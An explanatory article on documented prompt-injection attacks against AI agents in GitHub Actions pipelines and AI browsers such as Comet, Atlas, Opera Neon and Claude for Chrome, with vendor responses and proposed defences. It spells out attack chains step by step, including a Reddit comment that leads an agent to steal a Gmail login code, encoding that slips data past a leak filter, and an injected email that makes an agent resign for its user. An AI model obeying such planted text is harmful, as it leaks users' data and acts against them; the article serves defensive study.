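# Documented cases of prompt injection in CI/CD pipelines and AI browsers

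## How untrusted text reaches a model in a build pipeline and in a browser

Prompt injection is text from an outsider that a language model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. The outsider can type it into a chat window. In the indirect form, which matters more for deployed products, the text is in something the model reads during a task, such as a web page or a bug report, and the person who set the task may never look at it. When models only wrote replies, an injection could do little more than spoil a reply. Many models now run as agents, which means that the model chooses actions and the software around it carries them out with whatever permissions the owner has granted.

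AI agents in build pipelines and web browsers read a lot of text written by strangers while holding someone else's credentials. Build pipelines are the automated systems that software projects use to test and publish their code. Browser agents work in a browser where the user has already logged in to mail, shops and a bank. Since the summer of 2025, researchers have demonstrated prompt injections against both kinds of agent, and in early 2026 one such injection was part of the compromise of a real software release.

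Prompt injection is older than both AI browsers and AI agents in build pipelines. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026), a study of AI agents in software pipelines, traces it to Perez and Ribeiro, who showed in 2022 that hostile instructions in a model's input could divert the model from its intended task. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues extended the attack to third-party content that the model retrieves itself, with working exploits against Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion services.

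### One stream of text

A conventional program can keep commands separate from data. To inject code into a database query, for example, an attacker has to write text that the database will parse as a command, and the programmer can prevent this by neutralising the few characters that would begin one. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the fetched document as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words).

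Developers label the parts of the model's input, and model companies train their models to give an operator's words more weight than a stranger's. But the labels are part of the same input, and they work only as well as training has taught the model to respect them. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* that, unlike in older attacks, the attacker needs only to influence meaning, not to control an interpreter's syntax. Any phrasing that changes what the model does will work.

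An agent that ignored every imperative sentence would be of little use, because legitimate requests can be imperative too. A good bug report lists steps for reproducing the fault, and a contributor may ask the reviewer to start with a particular file.

So the separation holds some of the time. Isbarov and colleagues cite InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark in which agents built on GPT-4 complied with the attacker in 24% of indirect injections. GPT-4 is now an old model, and they also report that recent models increasingly resist plain instructions in an issue or a pull request. But these models don't resist reliably, and an outsider who loses nothing when an attempt fails can keep rewording the instructions.

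### From a stranger's issue to a shell

Continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD) automatically tests, builds and publishes software when something happens in a code repository. The hosting site GitHub provides this through a service called GitHub Actions. A project's maintainers write a workflow, a file in the repository that specifies which steps to run and which events trigger them. GitHub runs the steps on a temporary machine called a runner. Only the team can trigger some events, such as a new commit to the main branch, but almost anyone can trigger others. On most open-source repositories, anyone with an account can post an issue (a public report or request), and an outsider can usually submit a pull request (a proposed change) from a fork, their own copy of the project.

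GitHub gives each workflow run a temporary credential, the GITHUB_TOKEN, with permissions configured in the repository. Maintainers can also store other credentials as secrets for their workflows, such as a key for paid calls to a model or a token for publishing a package.

Wang, Hou and colleagues use a simplified version of a workflow from the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to show how text in an issue reaches an agent. The workflow labeled new issues. When someone opens an issue, GitHub starts the workflow and gives it a record of the event, including the issue's title and body. The maintainers' prompt for choosing labels has placeholders for the title and body. The workflow fills these in before sending the prompt to the model, so the model receives the stranger's text and the maintainers' instructions in a single block. Another setting lets any GitHub user trigger the agent.

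The stranger's text can then affect the pipeline in two ways. If the model takes part of the issue for an instruction, it may misuse the agent's tools, which Wang, Hou and colleagues call prompt-to-agent injection. The text can also affect a later step through the agent's answer, which they call prompt-to-script injection. In the labelling workflow, a second job feeds the list of labels that the model returned to a script, which applies them. The script contains no AI and would pass an ordinary security review, yet its input now depends on what a stranger wrote. Taking every tool away from the agent therefore does not remove the risk if a later step trusts its output.

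Wrong labels do little harm, but the same arrangement becomes dangerous as the agent is allowed to do more. The example workflows that vendors publish for others to copy vary widely in what they allow. In the examples that Isbarov and colleagues ran, Google's Gemini agent could use five shell commands, all for printing or searching text, while Cline, another coding agent, could run any command on the runner. Anthropic's example for sorting issues put no limit on the agent's tools and let users without write access to the repository trigger it. The standard step that copies a repository onto the runner also leaves the GITHUB_TOKEN in a file there unless the workflow's author turns this off, so an agent that can only read files may still be able to read the token.

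Isbarov and colleagues assume an attacker who has no administrator rights, cannot push to the main branch or see any secret, and can post only through the public forms. This attacker can write titles, descriptions and comments, and can also add files to a pull request, including the agent instruction files (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and the like) that coding agents load as guidance from the project's owner.

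### pull_request and pull_request_target

A GitHub workflow that reacts to pull requests can use either of two similarly named triggers, `pull_request` or `pull_request_target`, and the choice determines what a run started by an outsider can access. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains the difference.

When `pull_request` triggers a workflow, GitHub takes the workflow file from the merge commit, the version of the project that would result from accepting the change. If the pull request comes from a fork, a stranger controls that commit and could have rewritten the workflow. GitHub therefore gives the run a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN and no access to other secrets, and may require a maintainer to approve the run first.

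When a pull request from a fork triggers a workflow through `pull_request_target`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the project's default branch and, unless the workflow's author specifies otherwise, takes the code from there too. Because the person who opened the pull request can't change either one, GitHub gives the run access to the project's secrets and a token that may have write access.

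GitHub regards the arrangement as safe by default because none of the fork's code runs. Workflow authors often undo this default by having the workflow fetch and build the fork's version, because they want to test an outsider's change with the secrets available (to download a private component, for example). The outsider's build script then runs with the project's credentials. Security researchers call this a "pwn request". It caused several supply-chain compromises that involved no language model. These are attacks that reach a program's users through its build or distribution.

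The usual advice to prefer `pull_request` is based on the risk of running a fork's code, but a pull request's title and description can steer an AI agent even if nothing from the fork executes. Isbarov and colleagues argue that the agent has become the privileged actor in the run, and that the advice protects less than it did because a manipulated agent can still leak the GITHUB_TOKEN or write a misleading review. The model's API key is also normally a secret, and runs from forks do not get secrets under `pull_request`, so maintainers who want every outside contribution reviewed automatically have a reason to use `pull_request_target` instead. Google's published Gemini workflow uses the safer `pull_request` trigger, but its documentation offers `pull_request_target` as an option, with a security warning.

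GitHub tightened its defaults in 2026. In June, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard checkout step that refuses the common forms of pwn request, and scheduled the same change for the older supported versions in July. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) then announced that public repositories would block the `pull_request_target` trigger from that date unless their own policy allowed it. GitHub had first planned the block for 2 November. Private repositories keep the old behaviour.

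These changes deal with strangers' pull requests, and mainly with the code in them. Agents triggered by a new issue or comment never used `pull_request_target`, and GitHub warns that workflows triggered by issue comments can also run with secrets. In November 2026, two security developers at the Python Software Foundation warned that several triggers allow a complete stranger to start a workflow that may have access to secrets, according to Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026).

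### From a web page to a logged-in session

An AI browser is a browser or browser extension with a built-in model that reads pages and can click, type and navigate for the user. Perplexity announced Comet in July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas that October, and Anthropic offers an extension called Claude for Chrome. The user typically enters a request in a side panel, and a common request is to summarise the page on screen.

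The browser first has to convert the page into input a model can read. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, describes three options from his experience of running such an agent. The first is to pass on the page's raw markup, which works for simple pages, but on a real site a single text box for a weight in kilograms took more than a hundred lines. The second is the accessibility tree, which browsers maintain for screen readers. It reduces each element to a role, a label, a description and a state, so the same text box takes only a few lines, with a reference number the model can use. The third is a screenshot, sometimes with numbered boxes drawn over the buttons. It keeps the layout, but models often miss small targets such as the days in a calendar. Vardanyan's own system combines the tree with occasional screenshots.

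All of these carry outsiders' words to the model. A web page rarely has only one author. A shop's page includes customer reviews, and a forum thread is almost entirely strangers' posts. A person who wants the gist of an article skips the comments, but the model may receive them along with the article. Markup can also contain text that the page's styling hides from readers, and a screenshot can contain words inside a picture.

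After reading a page, the model returns a structured request, such as to type certain words into element 39 or open another address. The browser carries it out, captures the new state of the page and sends that to the model for the next step. All this can happen inside the user's sessions. If the user has logged in to a mail service, the agent can open the mailbox without a password, and the service receives requests that look like the user's own. Vardanyan argues that even a 1% rate of successful attacks is too high for an agent with privileges across banking, email and company systems. He has an interest in this conclusion, because he founded a company that builds browser agents and favours narrow tools with limits fixed in code. The arithmetic holds regardless, since a rare failure has many chances to occur when an agent reads hundreds of pages a week.

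Browsers already have a defence against one site taking data from another, the same-origin policy, which stops code from one website reading another website's data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, state it exactly. The origin of a page *w* has three parts:

*o(w)* = (scheme, host name, port number)

The scheme is the protocol at the front of the address, and the port is a number that identifies a service on the host. Two pages share an origin only if their scheme, host and port all match. The encrypted and unencrypted versions of a page therefore have different origins, as do the versions of a site with and without "www". When a script on page *w*ₖ requests data that belongs to page *w*ₛ, the browser grants the request only if the pages have the same origin, *o(w*ₖ*)* = *o(w*ₛ*)*.

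The same-origin policy restricts scripts. A person who copies an account number from a bank's page and pastes it into a form on another site has authorised the transfer, and the browser does not interfere. An agent can move data between sites in the same way. It opens the bank's page and reads it, and the content stays in the interaction history, the running record of requests, observations and replies that gives the model its context at each step. The agent then opens the second site and types the number into the form. No script on one site has requested data from the other, so the browser never compares their origins.

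An attacker who can write on the second site can exploit this by injecting an instruction to enter what the agent saw earlier. The instruction then works much like a script that runs on the agent. The leak can also happen without an attacker. Wang, Chen and colleagues describe a page that displays another site's page in a frame. When the user asks the agent to write a summary of everything visible into a text box on the outer page, the agent copies the inner site's data across. They propose restoring the separation between sites by labeling whatever the agent reads with its origin and asking for the user's consent before the agent writes across sites.

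### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of sending information out. This combination makes agents like these worth attacking because whoever supplies the content may be able to collect the data.

| Element | Build pipeline | AI browser |
|---|---|---|
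| Private data | GITHUB_TOKEN, stored secrets, private code | Mail, accounts and documents behind the user's logins; earlier pages in the interaction history |
| Untrusted content | Issues, comments, pull requests and the files in them | Any web page, including strangers' posts on a site the user trusts |
| A way to send data out | Public comments, commits, network requests | Forms, posts and messages; visits to an address with the data in it |

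The last row is the easiest to underestimate. In some of the pipelines that Isbarov and colleagues tested, a sandbox blocked connections to outside machines, but the agent could still leak data through the comment it normally posted on the pull request. In a public repository, anyone can read that comment, including the attacker.

Willison's trifecta describes the conditions for data theft well, but an agent that lacks one of the three can still do harm with whatever it has permission to approve, change or spend. Isbarov and colleagues therefore overstate the trifecta's role when they call it the precondition for prompt injection attacks. Their own experiments include injections that need no private data and send nothing out, such as one that persuades an AI reviewer to pass over a security flaw and one that keeps the model working to run up the owner's bill.

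### Who starts the agent, and how many there are

The two settings differ most in whether a user has to be present. A pipeline can run with no user present, so an attacker can start the agent at any time by posting an issue. If the repository is public, the attacker can also read the workflow file beforehand and learn the trigger, the prompt and often the agent's tools. An AI browser usually does nothing until its user sets a task, so the attacker has to leave text where some user's agent is likely to find it and wait for that to happen.

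GitHub can hold an outsider's workflow run, and so keep the agent from starting, until a maintainer approves it. Isbarov and colleagues note that this approval doesn't sanitize the contribution or restrict the agent once it runs. Requiring approval also means the agent can't run unattended, which is what the project installed it to do. Restrictions on who may invoke an agent are also uncommon in reusable components. Wang, Hou and colleagues examined 1,033 components from GitHub's AI category and related searches and found that only 21 had an explicit control over who could call them, though many of the 1,033 were simple wrappers around a model or not AI at all.

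In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub's code and found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. They infer that thousands of public repositories run the configurations they studied, but the search alone cannot establish this, because a file that names one of these actions may run it only for the project's own members, on a timer, or with no credential worth stealing. Wang, Hou and colleagues searched for workflows that use the components in their own collection and gathered 13,392 files from 10,792 repositories. These figures measure how widely projects have adopted the agents, so they are an upper limit on how many of the workflows found could be open to a stranger.

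## July to October 2025: hidden page text and screenshots steer Perplexity's Comet

Perplexity released Comet on 9 July 2025, at first only to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan and some people from a waiting list, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. On 25 July, Brave reported to Perplexity that a stranger could take over the browser's assistant with a Reddit comment. Brave found the flaw while examining Comet for comparison with the agent it was building into its own assistant, Leo. Brave makes a browser that competes with all those it tested that year.

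### From a Reddit comment to a login code

Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, did the research, and he and Shivan Kaul Sahib, the company's vice president for privacy and security, wrote it up. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe a demonstration that begins with a comment under a Reddit post. The attacker puts instructions for the assistant behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. The user opens the post in Comet and presses the button for a summary. Comet passes part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request, and the model acts on the comment. The user does nothing further. The agent then takes four steps:

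1. It opens the user's account page on Perplexity's site and reads the email address there.
2. It starts a fresh login with that email address, and Perplexity emails the user a one-time password.
3. It opens Gmail, where the user has already logged in, and reads the password.
4. It replies to the attacker's comment on Reddit with the email address and the password.

Anyone who reads the reply before the password expires can log in to Perplexity as the user. The user was already logged in to Perplexity, so in the second step the agent used a slightly altered form of the site's address. The browser treats that address as a different host, where the existing session did not apply.

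Nothing reaches the attacker until the fourth step, when the agent types into Reddit the private data it read on other sites. By then the agent has already read the account page and the mailbox, which a script on Reddit could not have done. The same-origin policy never applies because no script takes part.

Each site worked normally during the attack. Reddit accepted a comment, Perplexity sent a code to someone who asked to log in, and Gmail showed mail to a browser with a valid session. The attacker did not need a conventional exploit of a programming error, such as one that allowed a hostile script to run inside Gmail's pages, or even a website. Chaikin and Sahib conclude that the same-origin policy is effectively useless against such an attack.

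They also write that the agent's access could extend to banks, company systems and cloud storage. They inferred this because the agent works inside whatever sessions the user has open, but they demonstrated only the theft of one email address and one login code. The inference is sound for anything the agent can read on a page but weaker for payments, which a bank may ask the customer to confirm on another device. Users of the forum Hacker News discussed the post under a title with the claim that any site could "drain your bank account", which Brave had not shown. Brave reported no real victims.

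### The fixes, and an earlier warning

Perplexity acknowledged the report on 27 July, two days after receiving it, and put in a first fix. Brave tested again on 28 July, found the fix incomplete and sent more details. On 11 August it gave a week's notice that it would publish. A test on 13 August suggested that Perplexity had now fixed the vulnerability, and Brave published on 20 August. Chaikin and Sahib then added a note to their post saying that they had tested further, found that Perplexity still had not fully mitigated this kind of attack, and reported it again. The note is undated, but Simon Willison cited it on 25 August. Their timeline records no later test.

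According to PPC Land, Perplexity's head of communications gave a different account, saying "This vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked directly with Brave on the repair. A vendor can block one set of instructions fairly quickly, but an attacker can then write another, so both accounts could be accurate if Perplexity meant the attack in the demonstration and Brave meant variations on it.

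Perplexity had seen such variations before it released the browser. In April 2025 it hired Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, to attack Comet's assistant. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes five working exploits. In each, the user asked for a summary of a hostile page, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server. One page was disguised as a check against automated abuse and instructed the assistant to copy out the text of a second page, which redirected to Gmail. Another presented its article as several pieces that the assistant had to collect and join, one of which was the user's mailbox. The testers also forged system messages and, in one case, a user message that gave the attacker's site permission to receive personal data.

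The testers accidentally misspelled words in one forged system message, and the agent accepted it. When they corrected the spelling, the agent identified the message as fraudulent and ignored it. So the model could detect some forgeries, but a change that would mean nothing to a human reader was enough to prevent detection.

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says the audit helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. But Brave's attack that July again began with a request for a summary and reached Gmail, so the general route was still open despite whatever Perplexity had changed.

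### Faint text in a screenshot

Brave reported a second flaw in Comet on 1 October 2025, and the next day Perplexity made the browser free to everyone. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in an image as faint light blue text on a yellow background, which a person would be unlikely to notice. According to Willison's commentary of the same title, the user asked who had made the picture, but the assistant instead followed the hidden instructions to find the user's email address on the Perplexity account page and open an outside URL containing it. The owner of the outside site could then read the email address in the site's visit logs.

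A filter that inspects only a page's text misses words that are part of an image. Removing invisible elements from the markup does not help either. But the attack requires the user to take a screenshot of the page that contains the image, which people do less often than ask for a summary.

Chaikin and Sahib showed that Comet's assistant acted on barely visible words in a screenshot. They suggest that Comet extracted the words with text recognition and passed them to the model with the user's question, but they could not confirm this because Comet's code is not public. A model that accepts images could also have read the words directly from the screenshot.

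### Fellou and Opera Neon

On 21 October, the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, Brave published the screenshot attack and a flaw in the Fellou browser. Fellou showed some resistance to hidden instructions but obeyed visible ones. It also sent a page's content to the model when the user only asked it to open the page, without requesting a summary. In Willison's account of the demonstration, the agent opened the hostile page, went to Gmail to read the subject line of the latest email, and was meant to send it to an outside site. Brave had reported the flaw to Fellou on 20 August. Brave's post does not record whether Fellou or Perplexity fixed the October flaws, as Willison pointed out at the time.

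The third product was Opera Neon, which was then in early public testing. In *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, Chaikin and Sahib put their instructions in a page element with its opacity set to zero. The text was invisible to readers, but Neon's assistant processed the page's whole markup. When the user asked for a summary, the assistant went to the user's Opera account page, read the email address and sent it to the attacker's server.

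Brave filed this report on 14 October through Opera's bug bounty programme, which closed it three days later as "Not Applicable". Opera says that the system rejected the report because it lacked written steps for reproducing the attack, and that staff found it during a manual check on 20 October. Opera asked Brave to delay publication and deployed a fix that night. Brave confirmed that its attack no longer worked.

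Opera rated the flaw as low-risk. Its staff could reproduce the attack only 10% of the time, and the user had to visit a particular page and then give the right command. These limits reduce the risk less than they seem to, because the command in Brave's demonstration was a request for a summary, one of the most common things to ask such an assistant. At a 10% success rate, an attacker whose page drew a thousand such requests would collect about a hundred addresses.

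### Is the problem systemic?

Chaikin and Sahib argued in October that indirect prompt injection was "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers". They attributed all the attacks to browsers building the model's prompt without clearly separating the user's words from the page's, and then letting the model take powerful actions on the user's behalf.

Brave's findings were thin evidence about the market as a whole. Its researchers had succeeded against three browsers, but they did not say how many they had tried or whether any had resisted the attacks. They had also examined another tool, Nanobrowser, alongside Comet that summer, but published no finding about it. Brave stood to gain if people thought its rivals unsafe, which could have affected which products it tested and how it described the results. That interest does not account for the flaws themselves, however.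 Perplexity accepted the first report and changed its browser, and Opera reproduced the attack on Neon. The evidence for the Fellou and screenshot attacks comes from Brave's own demonstrations.

Companies with no competing browser to promote reached similar conclusions. Trail of Bits, whose client was Perplexity, writes that the weaknesses it found are not unique to Comet. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) reports that hidden prompts could make Comet display phishing links, and that Perplexity first underrated the finding and later raised its classification. ActiveFence sells security services, so it has an interest too. The vendors' own admissions are stronger evidence, because the vendors had a reason to say the opposite. Perplexity's security team wrote on 22 October that malicious prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry", according to PPC Land. Google's *Chrome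 Security* also calls the problem an open challenge for the agent in Chrome.

By June 2026, Brave had extended its claim beyond browsers. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes attacks on Tabstack, a web automation service from Mozilla, and Cotypist, a typing assistant. Cotypist's model runs on the user's computer, and instructions in a local document led it to suggest inserting the user's credentials. Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* confirms the Tabstack flaw and describes a patch.

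This supports the claim that no vendor has a complete defence, but it does not show that every AI browser will obey every hidden instruction. Fellou's partial resistance suggests that products differ.

### Willison's objection and Brave's answer

Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, agreed that Comet was unsafe but thought the argument also counted against Brave, which was building the same kind of feature into Leo. Brave had proposed that browsers separate the user's instructions from the page's content before sending both to the model. "If only it were that easy!" Willison replied. He said that in nearly three years of attempts, nobody had demonstrated a convincing way for a model to tell the two apart. He strongly expected that an agent in the browser "cannot be built safely".

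Separation was one of four measures in Brave's August post. The others were to check the model's proposed actions against the user's request, to ask the user before any sensitive action such as sending an email, and to keep agent browsing apart from ordinary browsing. In the Hacker News thread *Comet AI browser can get prompt injected from any site*, Sahib told critics that the checks on the model were "necessary, not sufficient", and that a measure that stops 90% of the easy attacks is worth having as long as it is not the only one. Another commenter argued that such percentages are misleading in security, because the attacker chooses the input and will look for one that gets through.

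Sahib called isolation the most important measure. It does not depend on the model's judgement. If the agent's browser is not logged in to the user's mail service, an injected instruction cannot make the agent read the mailbox. He conceded that it was hard to isolate the agent while keeping it useful, and suggested that this was why many vendors were putting agents into the ordinary browser.

Privacy Guides' *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature* (2025) reported that Brave released its own agent for testing in December 2025. Since May 2026, Brave has offered the feature in all release channels, off by default. The agent runs in a separate profile that shares no cookies, logins or site data with the user's normal one. A second model checks whether the agent's proposed actions match the user's request. This model never receives the raw page, so it is harder to inject, but Brave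 acknowledges that a hostile page could manipulate the first model into producing output that deceives the second. Brave decided against asking permission for each site because, in its experience, people learn to click through repeated warnings.

In a fresh profile, the agent in the Reddit demonstration would have found no logged-in Perplexity account or mailbox to read. That protection lasts only until the user logs in to something there, and many useful tasks require a login. Brave's own example of a task was booking a flight, which would probably require an airline account or a payment card. One commenter in the thread thought isolation was the best of Brave's proposals, but said that an agent confined to Reddit could still act there as the user, and could leak what it had read by loading an image from an address the attacker controls.

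## October 2025 to March 2026: address bars, links and extensions as further ways in

Between October 2025 and March 2026, security researchers published attacks in which AI browsers and extensions passed an outsider's text to the model as the user's own request, and the model treated it as one. Hidden text in a web page, by contrast, works only if the model mistakes it for something the user wants.

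If page text deceives the model, the vendor can train the model to resist better but can't be sure that the next wording will fail. But when the software labels a stranger's text as the user's, a programmer can often find and correct the faulty check.

### Instructions in a shared document

The first attack on ChatGPT Atlas used deception and appeared on 21 October 2025, the day OpenAI announced the browser. According to Futurism, a researcher who posts as P1njc70r wrote an instruction in barely legible grey text in a Google Docs file and asked for a summary. ChatGPT answered "Trust No AI" instead. The technology news site The Register repeated the test with the same result.

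Atlas had the same weakness that Brave had found in Comet, though the outcome was milder. The document changed a reply, but the agent took no action and exposed no data. The demonstration showed that Atlas's model could mistake a document's text for an instruction, but it did not establish how much harm such an instruction could do.

People tend to trust a colleague's document more than a stranger's comment. Olejnik, an independent researcher, steered Comet with hidden text and with the descriptions attached to images in documents and slides. He points out that a trusted collaborator can pass on the instructions by sharing a file. In his tests, the assistant displayed a message he had chosen and then gave a normal-looking answer, which would help conceal the manipulation.

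Fortune (2025) describes another early demonstration, in which a page's buttons contain hidden copy commands. When an agent clicks one, the page's code replaces whatever was on the user's clipboard, and the user may later paste the new contents without looking. Fortune counts this as a prompt injection, but the model only has to click the button and need not follow any instruction from the page.

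OpenAI had published little about its defences at launch. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that the announcement mostly referred readers to a July document about an earlier product. Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, then posted a longer account. According to Fortune, he listed systems for quickly detecting and blocking attack campaigns, and two features for users. "Logged out mode" lets the agent browse without the user's account credentials, and "Watch Mode" is meant to keep the user watching while the agent works on sensitive sites. The first limits what a deceived agent can reach and the second gives the user a chance to stop it, but neither makes the model harder to deceive.

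### A malformed address in the address bar

Atlas has a single box for both web addresses and requests to the agent, so the browser has to decide which one the user has entered. On 24 October, Jordà (2025) showed in *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* how an outsider could exploit that decision. Jordà works for NeuralTrust, which sells security for AI systems.

The attacker writes a string that begins like a web address and contains something resembling a site's name, followed by instructions in ordinary language. A deliberate formatting error makes the address invalid. When the string reaches the address bar, Atlas tries to read it as an address, fails, and treats all of it as a request instead. The agent then receives the instructions as if the user had typed them.

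The user has to put the string in the address bar, by pasting it or clicking on it. Jordà suggests that an attacker could place it behind a "Copy link" button, since few people read a long address before pasting it. The attack deceives the user into believing that the string is a link. The model then receives it through a channel reserved for the user, with no sign that someone else wrote it.

In the demonstration, the agent opened NeuralTrust's website. Jordà also describes instructions to open a fake Google login page or delete files from the user's Google Drive as possible abuses, but he shows no test of either. He writes that text entered in the box may face fewer safety checks than text from a page. Opening a harmless site is weak evidence for this, because the agent might still have asked for confirmation before deleting anything.

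Ordinary code could block this attack. Jordà recommends that the browser reject anything that looks like an address but fails the format check, and that users choose explicitly between visiting a site and asking the agent. He published on the day he confirmed the flaw, and his timeline lists no report to OpenAI and no reply.

### A link that carries a request

The attack that LayerX named CometJacking also put the attacker's words in place of the user's, but it needed only one click. LayerX, which sells browser security to companies, reported the flaw to Perplexity on 27 August 2025, and The Hacker News' *CometJacking* (2025) covered it on 4 October.

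Search sites commonly let a link contain search terms, so people can share a ready-made search. On an ordinary search engine, clicking such a link at worst opens an unwanted page of results. Perplexity's links could also contain a question, but in Comet the question went to an assistant that could read the user's connected mail and calendar.

LayerX's link contained a request and a setting that specified which collection of material Perplexity should search. When LayerX set this to a value Perplexity did not recognise, the assistant consulted its memory of earlier work for the user instead of searching the web. The request instructed the assistant to collect private data, convert it into a standard encoding and send it to the attacker's server. The encoding was meant to evade Perplexity's safeguard against sending out such data, and the safeguard did not detect the encoded version and let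 it through.

One of LayerX's demonstration links copied the messages from a connected email account, and another copied calendar invitations. LayerX says an attacker might also send email as the user or search a company's shared files, but it did not demonstrate either. Olejnik describes the same kind of link and writes that Comet treated the click as if the user had typed the instruction.

Comet therefore followed the link's instructions with the user's authority. The weakness resembles cross-site request forgery, a web attack in which one site causes the user's browser to send a request to another site where the user is logged in. Websites usually prevent it by checking that a request began on their own pages. Comet could have displayed the question from the link and waited for the user to submit it. The leak check would be harder to fix, because an attacker can disguise data in many ways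 and a filter has to anticipate them all.

Perplexity told LayerX that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". That is hard to reconcile with a demonstration in which a link copied a user's email. LayerX does not mention a fix in its post.

### An extension that writes in the prompt field

*ChatGPT, GenAI Tools Open to 'Man in the Prompt' Browser Attack* (Eshed, 2025) describes a related attack that LayerX had published in July 2025. The attack targeted assistants that people use through a website rather than AI browsers. According to SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data*, LayerX tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek.

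The prompt box for these assistants is part of the web page, so a browser extension that can run scripts in the page can read the box or write in it. LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes two demonstrations. LayerX's extension for ChatGPT asked for no special permissions. It received a question from a remote server, opened ChatGPT in a background tab, submitted the question, sent the answer to an outside log and deleted the conversation from the user's history. For Gemini, the extension wrote in the side panel that Google had added to Gmail, Docs and other office applications, even when the panel was closed.

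The attacker first needs a malicious or compromised extension in the victim's browser. LayerX says that 99% of business users have at least one extension and 53% have more than ten, but these figures include harmless extensions. An extension that can alter a page can also read whatever the page displays, so it can steal data without an assistant. The assistant mainly makes the theft faster and broader. Gemini can search the user's mail, files and contacts, and anything colleagues have shared, so one question can retrieve what the extension would otherwise have to collect page by page.

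Here too, the model isn't deceived, since the text arrives through the user's own input box. But the assistant's vendor can't easily patch the flaw, because browsers let extensions change pages by design and a website can't reliably tell an extension's typing from a person's. LayerX names several extensions in Chrome's store that write prompts for legitimate reasons. It reported the Gemini attack to Google, but its post doesn't include a reply. LayerX, which sells a similar service, advises monitoring what extensions do inside the browser and blocking the risky ones.

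### A web page that could send prompts to Claude's extension

Koi Security researcher Oren Yomtov found that any web page could send instructions to Anthropic's Chrome extension, which had more than three million users. Koi called the technique ShadowPrompt, and The Hacker News (2026) reported it in March 2026.

Chrome extensions can receive messages from web pages. Anthropic's extension accepted one type of message that contained a prompt, which it passed directly to Claude. Anthropic had added this message type for a demonstration for new users. The extension was supposed to accept such messages only from Anthropic's own site, but it accepted them from any subdomain of claude.ai.

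One of these subdomains hosted code from Arkose Labs, which supplies the puzzles that websites use to tell people from automated programs. Yomtov noticed a version number in the address of a puzzle component, searched for earlier versions, and found an old one still online with two programming errors. It accepted messages without checking which website sent them, and it inserted text from those messages into its page as live code. A flaw that lets an outsider run a script inside someone else's site is called cross-site scripting.

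The attack combined these flaws in four steps:

1. The user visits the attacker's page, which loads the old puzzle component in an invisible frame.
2. The page sends the component a message with a script hidden in it, and the component runs the script.
3. The script, which now runs on a subdomain of claude.ai, sends a prompt to the extension.
4. The extension checks where the message came from, accepts it, and enters the prompt in Claude's side panel as a request from the user.

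ShadowPrompt only requires the user to visit the page, while Brave's attacks on Comet also required the user to ask for a summary or a screenshot. In Koi's demonstration, a malicious site obtained a lasting access token for the user's Gmail, Drive and contacts. Koi says an attacker could also export the user's conversations with Claude and send email as the user. Its post describes no attack on real users.

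Training Claude to distrust web pages would not have prevented this, because the prompt did not reach Claude as part of a page. A cautious model might still have refused an especially dangerous request, but only if it would have refused the same request from its user.

Yomtov reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026, Anthropic released a version that accepted these messages only from the exact address https://claude.ai, so a script on any other subdomain would fail the check, much as it would under the same-origin policy. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later because people with older versions of the extension remained exposed while the puzzle component was vulnerable. Arkose Labs received a separate report on 3 February and fixed the component on 19 February. A full retest on 24 February showed that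 the attack no longer worked.

Anthropic closed the route completely within weeks, before the public heard of it. The fix did not make Claude more resistant to instructions in a page that a user asks it to read.

### OpenAI trains a model to attack Atlas

To defend against attacks that do deceive the model, vendors have to keep looking for wordings that succeed. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes how the company automated that search.

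OpenAI trained a language model to attack its Atlas browser agent, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success over many attempts. The attacker model writes injections intended to make the agent carry out a harmful action. While reasoning about an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which predicts how the agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's predicted reasoning and actions. The attacker model can use this record to revise and retest the draft several times before settling on a final version.

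If an agent reads the injected text, considers obeying it and then decides it looks suspicious, its reasoning record shows what aroused the suspicion. This makes the record much more useful than a bare report of success or failure. OpenAI does not disclose these records to outside users, and argues that this gives its own attacker an advantage over criminals. It chose reinforcement learning partly because an attack such as a bank transfer takes many steps, and the attacker learns only at the end whether it worked.

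OpenAI says that the trained attacker can direct an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. It also says the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. In the published example, the attacker places an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, follows its instructions and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

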